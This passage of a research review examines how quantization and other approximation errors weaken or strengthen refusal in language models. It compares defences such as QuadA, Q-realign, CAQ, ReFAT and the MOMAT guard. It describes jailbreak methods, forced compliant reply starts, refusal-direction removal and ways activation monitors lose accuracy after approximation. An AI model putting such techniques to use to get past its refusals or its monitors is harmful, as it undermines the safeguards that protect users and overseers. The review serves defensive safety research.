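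If their claim is right, harmful and benign prompts should also become harder to tell apart. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) compared how well six models separate the two at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At every layer, they converted the activation just before the reply into a ranked list of words that the model might be preparing to use, then counted words about refusal, risk and illegality among the top 100. Their score is the AUC of this count for telling dangerous prompts from benign ones that also sound alarming.

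Quantizing to 8 bits changed this score by at most 0.011. Quantizing to 4 bits changed it by at most 0.006 in four of the models. In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit quantization lowered the score from 0.895 to 0.854, so the model separated harmful and benign prompts slightly less well, but its share of harmful replies also fell, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

The score probably mixes recognition of harm with preparation to refuse. It was only 0.593 in a version of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, but Llorente-Saguer's probes still separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly after the same kind of edit. The score is therefore better evidence that ordinary quantization preserves preparation to refuse than that it preserves the harmful and benign clusters.

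### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya studied fewer models than most of the audits (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) but measured the changes more carefully. The study's main 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest available value, with one scale for every 64 weights.

Each comparison is paired, meaning the original and the quantized copy receive the same prompts. Only prompts with different outcomes affect the result. If 68 prompts get a harmful reply from the copy alone and 33 from the original alone, the shift over 562 prompts is (68 − 33)/562, or 6.2 percentage points. A statistical test then estimates how often chance would split those 101 prompts at least this unevenly.

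Kaya used the 8-bit copies as a baseline for how many outcomes can change without a clear shift in the overall rate. Running the original twice gave identical text, which rules out random variation in the software.

In one setting, which Kaya calls a forced start, the program supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. This tests how easily a model returns to refusing once a harmful reply has begun. In the other, a free start, the model received jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and opened the reply itself. The table gives the change in the share of harmful or compliant replies at 4 bits, in percentage points, according to a judge model:

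| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start, 562 requests | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start, 400 jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Two of these changes are statistically clear. With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original model. With a free start, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The Llama result first appeared on a separate set of 200 prompts, and Kaya then confirmed it on these 400.

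With human labels, the Qwen2.5-3B shift was 19.4 points instead of 6.2. The program cut replies off after 128 tokens, often just as the model was starting to comply. Kaya, the only annotator, counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to fulfill the request, while the judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself.

The human estimate of 19.4 points is also much less certain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge found a difference, but these contribute only about 4.4 points. The rest comes from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge found no difference, and a single pair in that sample can represent almost 16 prompts and move the estimate by 2.8 points. The labels strongly support the direction of the shift, but its size remains very uncertain.

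The quantized copy of Llama seems to have complied less because it had become more sensitive to the jailbreak style, not necessarily better at detecting harm. It refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in that style, compared with 9.5% for the original, while its refusals of plain safe questions hardly changed. The effect disappeared when Kaya made the replies to the jailbreak prompts begin with "Sure, here is", so it apparently depends on how the model opens its reply.

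Loss of general ability doesn't explain these results either. Kaya measured this loss by how much probability each quantized copy assigned to the original's replies to harmless prompts. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, did worst on this measure in all three models but didn't make Qwen2.5-3B more harmful with a forced start. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least ability of the three at 4 bits but showed the largest shift with a free start.

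### Reversing, shuffling and rescaling the error

A 4-bit copy differs from its original by a particular error in each weight. The observed shift might depend on those exact errors, or it might be what any errors of the same size would usually cause. To tell these apart, Kaya subtracted the original weights W from the rounded ones to get the error E, then built new copies with altered versions of E.

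Suppose that a group contains just three weights, 0.37, −0.12 and 0.55, and that rounding turns them into 0.40, −0.20 and 0.60. The errors are 0.03, −0.08 and 0.05. The controls would then look like this:

| Copy | How the error changes | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding, W + E | unchanged | 0.40, −0.20, 0.60 |
| Mirror, W − E | opposite sign | 0.34, −0.04, 0.50 |
| Shuffled | same errors on different weights in the group | 0.42, −0.09, 0.47 |
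| Gaussian | random values with the same overall length | varies with each draw |
| Half, W + ½E | half as large | 0.385, −0.16, 0.575 |
| Double, W + 2E | twice as large | 0.43, −0.28, 0.65 |

The mirror, shuffled and Gaussian copies change the weights by as much as real rounding does. The shuffled copies also keep the same set of error values in each group, so they test whether it matters which weight gets which error. All the controls store their weights at 16 bits. As a check, Kaya also stored W + E at 16 bits, and that copy reproduced both shifts.

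| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Rescaling the real quantization error changed behaviour almost in proportion, and reversing it reversed the estimated shift. Neither result with reversed error is statistically clear by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the actual quantized model.

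Reversing the sign of the rounding error helps show whether the error scatters activations or pushes them one way. Scattering should have about the same effect with either sign, while the effect of a push should reverse. Half the difference between the real and mirror results gives the part that reverses, which is 4.6 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 in Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum gives the part that doesn't, which is 1.6 and −3.3 points. Both models therefore behaved mostly as if the rounding error had pushed their activations, one toward compliance and the other toward refusal.

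These controls also weaken the case for using random noise to imitate quantization, as Zhang and colleagues did for nine of their ten models. Random changes the size of a real 4-bit weight error had almost no average effect, while the real error had a clear one. Zhang and colleagues added noise to activations and increased it until refusal was weakest, so their results may still hold for larger disturbances.

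Kaya concludes that both shifts are specific to the rounding error. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled copies averaged a shift of −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, so some of the effect remains when the errors are moved to different weights. The MXFP4 error was nearly at right angles to the main 4-bit error, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07, yet it shifted Llama-3.2-3B further in the same direction, by −16.0 points. This model may also have a general tendency to become more cautious when its weights change, but six random draws are too few to tell.

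Other ways of rounding to 4 bits gave different results. AWQ produced nearly the same shift as the main format in Qwen2.5-3B (+4.8 points) but not in Llama-3.2-3B (+1.0). GPTQ shifted Llama-3.2-3B by −5.2 points, and Kaya excluded the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because it was broken. The llama.cpp format Q4_K_M had no clear effect on either model, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for that format. Audits may therefore disagree partly because they tested different copies, even when those copies have the same name and number of bits.

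A general quality test can miss changes in how a model responds to jailbreak prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the half-size error lowered the log-probability of each token in the original model's replies by only 0.005 on average, equivalent to a rise of about 0.5% in perplexity. Yet the model's compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

### Movement along the refusal direction

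The controls show that the exact rounding error matters, but they don't show what it does inside the model. Kaya therefore measured where each copy's activations lay along the original model's refusal direction at the point where the reply begins. This is the closest published test of whether quantization changes refusal by moving activations toward the benign side. If it does, the activations of 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B should have moved away from refusal with a forced start, and those of 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B should have moved toward refusal with a free start.

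As predicted, the average position fell by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B and rose by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror copies moved the opposite way. The sizes of these shifts aren't comparable between models because each model has its own activation scale. In Qwen2.5-3B, the shift also grew with the error, from −0.36 when the error was halved to −2.16 when it was doubled.

But other copies of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far without giving more harmful replies. One of the Gaussian copies moved by −0.66 and the MXFP4 copy by −0.61. The real 4-bit copy moved further on the jailbreak prompts, by −1.42, and showed no clear change in behaviour on them. Across all 15 copies, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance.

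The correlation was slightly stronger in Llama-3.2-3B, at −0.54 across 14 copies. However, the copy with double the error complied least, even though it had moved away from refusal. With a forced start, the 4-bit copy moved about as much as with a free start (0.11 compared with 0.13), and its behaviour didn't change.

Average movement along this direction is therefore not enough to predict a change in refusal. One possible reason is that the models use additional refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models. The average also may not show how the few prompts near the threshold moved, and the response to those prompts is the most likely to change. Finally, the measurement covers only the start of the reply, and a model that starts to comply can still refuse later.

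A more direct test would compare prompts within one copy. If movement away from refusal causes the model to comply, the requests it newly answers should have moved further, or started closer to the threshold, than those it still refuses. Researchers could then move back only the activations for the newly answered requests and check whether the model refuses them again. Kaya's measurements are correlational, so even a perfect match between movement and behaviour wouldn't have shown that one caused the other.

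The study also can't show how common these effects are, because it covers only three models from two developers, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The controls cover only one setting for each of two models. Larger models may behave differently.

### The conflict over 8-bit results

Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.92% of harmful requests, up from 0.19%, when SmoothQuant rounded its activations to 8 bits. No study of 8-bit weights found anything close to this:

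| Study | Models | Change with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya | three, with a forced start | harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points |
| Kadadekar | four, in the GGUF format Q8_0 | refusals changed by at most 2.6 points |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | fulfilled requests changed by −1.3 and +3.1 points |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | six | harmful replies changed by −1.9 to +2.9 points |

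In Xu and colleagues' tests, storing Qwen-2.5-7B's cache as 8-bit integers flipped almost none of its refusals, although FP8 caches flipped more.

One possible explanation is that activations are harder to round accurately than weights, because their outliers can make a shared scale too coarse even at 8 bits. Weights also stay the same for every prompt, so whoever quantizes the model can choose the weights' scales in advance. A result for 8-bit weights therefore can't refute one for 8-bit activations.

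*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested models on harmful prompts with random changes to the text and found that rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits maintained safety. Rounding the weights alone to 4 bits tended to reduce safety, by 10.5% in Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights exact, so their models should have had less numerical error than those with 8-bit weights and activations.

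Careful 8-bit rounding of activations evidently doesn't have to weaken refusal. LLM.int8() rounds most activation entries to 8 bits before each multiplication and keeps the outlier channels at 16 bits, although Chhabra and Khalili describe it as quantizing only the weights. It left the refusal direction almost unchanged in their two Llama models. Prosvirnin and colleagues used the same method for their 8-bit copies, and it barely changed how often those models gave harmful replies.

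Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit setting seems to have been unusually coarse. It raised Llama-3.1's perplexity by 19%, an average loss of about 0.17 in the log-probability of each token. In Kaya's study, the 8-bit copies lost at most 0.002 and the main 4-bit copies between 0.04 and 0.14. The studies used different texts and models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the SmoothQuant result reflects a much bigger disturbance than 8-bit quantization normally causes. The small difference between Zhang and colleagues' fitted errors at 8 and 4 bits also suggests this.

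None of these studies repeats the SmoothQuant test on Llama-3.1-8B, so the conflict is unresolved. A replication would run the same 520 requests with exact weights and 8-bit activations, once with a single scale for a whole block of activations and once with a separate scale for each token. It would use both the model's own chat template and the generic one, and record the size of the rounding errors. If refusals disappeared only with the single scale, the cause would be that setting's coarser rounding of activations, and an operator could avoid the problem without using more bits.

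## Defences that keep the clusters apart

If approximation weakens refusal by moving harmful prompts among benign ones, a defence that keeps the two groups apart should preserve the refusals. A fall in harmful replies alone wouldn't confirm this, because the defence might make the model refuse more of everything or teach it another way to refuse. To rule these out, researchers need to count how many harmless requests the defended model refuses, and to run the same defence without the part that separates the groups.

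### Training with noise

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called QuadA, which a developer applies before releasing a model. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on people's preferences between replies. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. QuadA works in four steps:

1. Find the noise level at which the model gives the most harmful replies.
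2. Find the early layers where noise does the most damage.
3. Train the model to favour the preferred replies while adding that noise to those layers.
4. During the same training, reward the model for giving different prompts similar activations in the first layer.

The last two steps share one loss, which training makes as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ) − λ cos(a_i, a_j)

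Here π is the probability that the noisy model gives a reply, π₀ is the corresponding probability from a reference model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The activations a_i and a_j come from two different training prompts. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and λ to 0.5, and trained on 73,900 examples from the PKU-SafeRLHF safety dataset.

Extra safety training did little to protect the models from noise unless the training itself included noise. After QuadA, which trains with noise, the ASR under noise was at most 1.05% in all ten models, compared with 36% to 81% after the same training without noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR under noise was 69% before any extra training, 62% after training without noise, and 0.19% after QuadA.

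Training with noise 10% stronger than the most damaging level left the ASR between 22% and 62%. This is strange, because such a small excess shouldn't undo most of the benefit, especially since the QuadA models kept a low ASR across the whole range of noise tested. If the result is right, a developer would have to find each model's most damaging noise level quite precisely.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which layers received noise during training. Noise in the less sensitive layers hardly helped. Noise in every layer protected refusal about as well as noise in the sensitive layers alone, but raised perplexity substantially. This supports their finding that early errors weaken refusal most, at least for simulated noise. They report no tests of the trained models with TEAL, SmoothQuant or any other real technique, though they write that QuadA handles different approximation methods. Kaya's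 controls showed that real rounding errors can affect refusal differently from random errors of the same size, so protection against simulated noise may not extend to real approximation errors.

None of these comparisons isolates the similarity term, the only part of QuadA that comes from the clustering explanation. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they kept this term in the version trained without noise. If they did, most models trained with the term but without noise still answered more than half of the harmful requests. If they removed it along with the noise, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

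They support the term with one plot of first-layer activations from Llama-2-7B-chat after QuadA, in which the harmful prompts form a group clearly separate from the benign ones. They don't say whether they added noise for this plot, and without noise the two groups were already separate before QuadA.

The term also doesn't necessarily separate the clusters. As written, it applies to any two training prompts, not just two harmful ones, and a model can raise their similarity by adding the same vector to both activations. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (2, 2) to each gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), whose similarity is 0.92, though they are as far apart as before. A simpler explanation of QuadA's success is that the later layers learned to refuse despite the noise, which requires no change in the clusters.

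QuadA also improved resistance to jailbreak prompts. DRA, the attack that hides requests in word puzzles, succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 75.3% of the time before training, 58.4% after training without noise and 0.2% after QuadA. But a model that refused every word puzzle would do just as well on this test. Zhang and colleagues measured ordinary usefulness only by perplexity, which doesn't detect needless refusals, so the number of harmless requests the QuadA models refuse is unknown.

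### Choosing errors that favour refusal

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether restoring separation restores refusal. In its experiments, models stopped refusing because of fine-tuning, not numerical error. Companies often fine-tune a chat model by training it further on their own data, which can weaken refusal, especially if the data contain harmful examples. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with 5% harmful examples mixed in, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful replies to 40.4% of the requests in a subset of AdvBench.

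They measured the separation at each layer by

S = (distance between the groups' centres) / (average distance of a prompt from its own group's centre)

so S rises when the groups move apart or become more compact. They computed it from the full activation vectors, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot. Fine-tuning lowered S in most layers, and more harmful training examples lowered it further.

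Q-realign tries to reverse this while quantizing the fine-tuned model, by default to 8 bits for both weights and activations. Before fine-tuning, Tan and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer of the original chat model to separate 500 harmful prompts from 500 benign ones. Later, the quantization program adjusts two sets of numbers, a scale for each channel and the limits beyond which it clips large weights. It judges each adjustment on 150 harmful prompts and 50 benign ones. For a benign prompt, it tries to keep the layer's output unchanged. For a harmful prompt, it minimizes

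log(1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the quantized activation and w · h + b is the probe's score. This penalty is 3.05 at a score of −3, 0.69 at the boundary and 0.05 at a score of 3, so it pushes harmful prompts deeper into the harmful side.

Q-realign divides each channel's activations by a scale and multiplies the matching weights by the same scale. The scales would cancel in exact arithmetic, so they affect the output only by changing the rounding and clipping errors. Q-realign chooses scales whose errors move harmful prompts toward the harmful side, the opposite of the drift that Zhang and colleagues describe. Rounding errors at 8 bits are usually small, so clipping probably causes much of the movement, though Tan and colleagues don't test the two separately.

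The table shows the results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples:

| Model | Harmful replies, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% → 8.7% | 48.3% → 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1% → 4.0% | 68.8% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% → 5.8% | 74.3% → 72.8% |

After Q-realign, harmful replies from the Llama model fine-tuned with 5% harmful examples fell from 40.4% to 7.9%, and S rose across most layers. Tan and colleagues also generated text directly from the middle and later layers, and found more refusals there after Q-realign. They identified refusals using a list of phrases that includes "creativity" and "awesome coffee", so they could have counted some replies that aren't refusals.

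Ordinary 8-bit rounding probably doesn't explain the recovery, since 8-bit weights barely changed refusal in other studies. The mix of tuning prompts also mattered. When Tan and colleagues cut the harmful share of these prompts from 75% to 50%, harmful replies from the Llama model with 10% harmful training examples rose from 8.7% to 15.8%. With harmful prompts alone, harmful replies almost disappeared, but only because the model stopped writing coherently. The push toward the harmful side therefore seems to reduce harmful replies, as long as the mix includes enough benign prompts to keep the rest of the model stable.

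This is better evidence for the explanation than QuadA provides, but it doesn't show that the groups have to be compact or far apart. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse by adding a harmfulness direction, without making either group tighter. Q-realign pushes activations along a similar direction, and a model that refuses past some threshold along it would refuse more after such a push even if S stayed the same. The result supports the idea that refusal depends on where an activation lies, but the role of clustering is still unclear.

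Tan and colleagues didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests. MMLU would not detect a new tendency to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Benign activations barely moved in their plots, but these came from general instructions. Harmless requests that sound alarming probably lie closer to the boundary between benign and harmful prompts.

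The experiment also bears on the dispute over 8-bit activations. Zhang and colleagues used OmniQuant and measured an ASR of 33% on Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits. Q-realign also uses OmniQuant, but Tan and colleagues' 8-bit copy of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned without harmful examples, gave harmful replies to only 0.77% of requests under nearly the same generic template. The models differ and Q-realign deliberately favours refusal, so this doesn't refute the earlier figure. It shows that at least one model can refuse reliably with 8-bit activations.

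### Working on the outputs instead

A defence can also ignore the activations' positions altogether. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compare the quantized model's next-token probabilities with those of two full-precision models, the chat model and the base model from which developers made it. A quantized copy that drifts toward the base model may lose refusals. Their method, called CAQ, minimizes

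L = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α KL(base ‖ quantized)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the copy toward the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities. The second pushes the copy away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75 and use 128 passages from WikiText-2, with no harmful requests.

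With α at 1 and every token included, the loss has no minimum, although they claim it is lowest when the copy matches the chat model exactly. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the chat model gives one of them a probability of 0.4 while the base model gives it 0.6. If the copy gives that token a probability of q, then as q approaches zero the loss changes by about 0.4 log(1/q) − 0.6 log(1/q), or −0.2 log(1/q), which falls without limit. The loss therefore keeps falling as the copy moves past the chat model, away from the base model. This probably explains why perplexity reached 69,031 when they ran this version. Limiting each term to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43.

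The main test of safety was SafetyBench, with weights and activations both at 4 bits. OSTQuant, in the table, is the quantization method on which they built CAQ:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision chat model | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| CAQ | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

The CAQ paper isolates the part of the loss meant to protect safety, which Zhang and colleagues do not. Removing the push away from the base model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 60.1% to 57.5% and its perplexity from 8.41 to 8.29. But the score also varied by a point or so with other changes to the settings, and the recommended settings gave CAQ's best score in those comparisons, all of which used Llama-3.1-8B. On the other two models in the table, CAQ gained less than one point over OSTQuant.

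SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal, since Llama's score didn't change when Kharinaev and colleagues removed the model's refusal direction. Wee and colleagues report AdvBench results only in a plot for Qwen2-7B, where CAQ did better than the other quantization methods. They didn't measure the separation between harmful and benign activations or refusals of harmless requests. CAQ is quick, taking 26 minutes for Llama-2-7B compared with 22 for OSTQuant, but the evidence that it preserves refusal is weak.

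### Refusing without the usual signal

If refusal depends too heavily on one difference between harmful and benign prompts, a developer can train the model to refuse without it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) present a method for this, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. During part of the training, they remove the refusal direction from the activations of harmful prompts while teaching the model to refuse those prompts anyway. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They also train on ordinary helpful conversations without removing the direction.

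They chose this disturbance because they consider it close to the worst one possible. They added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors of the same length to activations, and found that the refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions rarely point along anything important, so this comparison is weak evidence of a worst case. Stronger evidence is that successful jailbreak prompts mostly stopped working when Yu and colleagues reset the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests.

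They compared ReFAT with ordinary training on the same refusals. The last column in the table gives the share of harmless but alarming XSTest prompts that each model answered, and the others give the ASR:

| Model and training | No attack | Refusal direction removed | GCG attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.4% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 96.4% |
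| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 13.3% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1% | 85.6% | 63.5% | 92.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 13.5% | 70.0% | 57.5% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.1% | 16.6% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 28.7% | 92.8% | 61.4% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 5.1% | 44.2% | 54.7% | 88.4% |
| ReFAT | 5.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 88.7% |

GCG is an automated attack that adds a string of text to a request. Ordinary training hardly protected Llama from either kind of interference, so the benefit came from removing the direction during training. General ability changed little, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 65.9 to 65.2. Training took about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning and no extra backward passes.

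ReFAT also has the best evidence on over-refusal. It didn't lower the share of harmless prompts answered any more than ordinary training did. But Yu and colleagues trained on 150 XSTest prompts and tested on another 100 from the same set. The test prompts probably resembled the training ones, so the model might more often refuse other harmless requests that sound alarming.

The results complicate the clustering explanation. After ReFAT, Llama still refused most harmful requests when their activations no longer differed from those of harmless requests along the refusal direction, so not every model needs that separation to refuse. The retrained model must use some other signal that may still separate harmful prompts well, perhaps one of the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues also report failures, including attacks that led the model to reply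 in Italian or in slang.

Yu and colleagues didn't test ReFAT on quantized models, but doing so would help settle how approximation weakens refusal. If approximation mainly weakens the refusal direction, a ReFAT model should keep most of its refusals under a method like TEAL. If the damage comes from garbled information in the first layers, ReFAT may offer little protection. Yu and colleagues found that the shift caused by jailbreaks lined up with the refusal direction in every part of the model except the earliest layers, where Zhang and colleagues locate most of the damage.

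### Monitoring an approximated model

An operator who can't retrain a model can instead monitor it for harmful requests, for example with a probe on its activations, usually trained at full precision. None of the studies of QuadA, Q-realign, CAQ or ReFAT tests whether such a probe still works after approximation. Tan and colleagues come closest, because they use full-precision probes to guide quantization. They report that the probes were more than 90% accurate at every layer, but they don't report their accuracy on the quantized activations.

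A numerical error e changes a linear probe's score by w · e. The constant part of the error moves every score equally, so the threshold ends up in the wrong place. The varying part shifts scores by different amounts and can change their order.

Suppose the scores of benign prompts average 0 and those of harmful prompts average 4, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and catches 95% of harmful ones. If approximation lowers every score by 1, the monitor catches only 75% of harmful prompts. If it raises every score by 1, the monitor flags 9% of benign prompts. The AUC stays the same in both cases.

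If approximation shifts the scores of harmful and benign prompts together, an operator could correct for this by running harmless prompts through the approximated model and choosing a new threshold, without collecting any harmful examples. Retraining the probe would be necessary only if the two groups' scores also overlapped more. Prosvirnin and colleagues' word-count score, which needs no training on activations, gives some reason for optimism because it ranked harmful and benign prompts almost as well at 8 bits as at 16. However, this result doesn't show that a threshold chosen at 16 bits still works at 8.

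The operator can avoid the problem by using a monitor that doesn't read the main model's activations, because approximating the model then can't affect the monitor's decision. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of this kind for quantized models on small devices. A separate encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, kept at full precision, turns each prompt into a vector, which the guard compares with stored examples of harmful and benign prompts. A small classifier decides whether to pass the prompt on to the main model.

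On Mistral-7B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, MOMAT reduced the attack success rate on AdvBench from 68.2% to zero. The system's refusal rate on harmless requests stayed at 12.7%, so the guard apparently blocked none that the model would have answered. The guard still needs testing on less familiar prompts, because a language model wrote the harmless test requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and the guard's stored examples are also generated pairs of harmful and benign prompts. The results also don't test the clustering explanation, because the quantized model is as likely as before to answer a harmful prompt that gets past the guard.

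### Who has to act

These defences require different people to do the work:

| Defence | Who acts | What they need | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuadA | developer, before release | preference data and each model's worst noise level | not measured |
| ReFAT | developer, before release | harmful and harmless requests with suitable replies | measured on XSTest |
| Q-realign | whoever quantizes the model | the chat model from before fine-tuning, and a few hundred harmful and benign prompts | not measured |
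| CAQ | whoever quantizes the model | base and chat versions, and 128 ordinary passages | not measured |
| MOMAT | operator, at run time | a separate encoder and a store of examples | measured on generated requests |

Training before release helps people who later compress the model without testing for refusal, because the protection is already built in. The developer pays for the training and has to anticipate errors from methods that others may choose later. Zhang and colleagues point out that the alternative, repeating safety training after approximation, would require data and computing power that some users, such as a hospital running a chat service, may not have.

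Adjusting a model during quantization can target the actual errors in that copy. It also takes fairly little compute. Tan and colleagues repaired a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Xu and colleagues' repairs for the KV cache, which protect certain layers or use finer scales, are also made during quantization. But these methods help only if the person making the copy knows that refusal is at risk.

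An operator can add a run-time defence to a copy of a model even if someone else made that copy. Gao and colleagues' method of pulling extreme activation entries back into their usual range is another example. Run-time defences add processing time to every prompt. Li and colleagues measured about 0.15 seconds per prompt just to search the stored examples on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. They report a far faster search on special memory hardware, but only in simulation.
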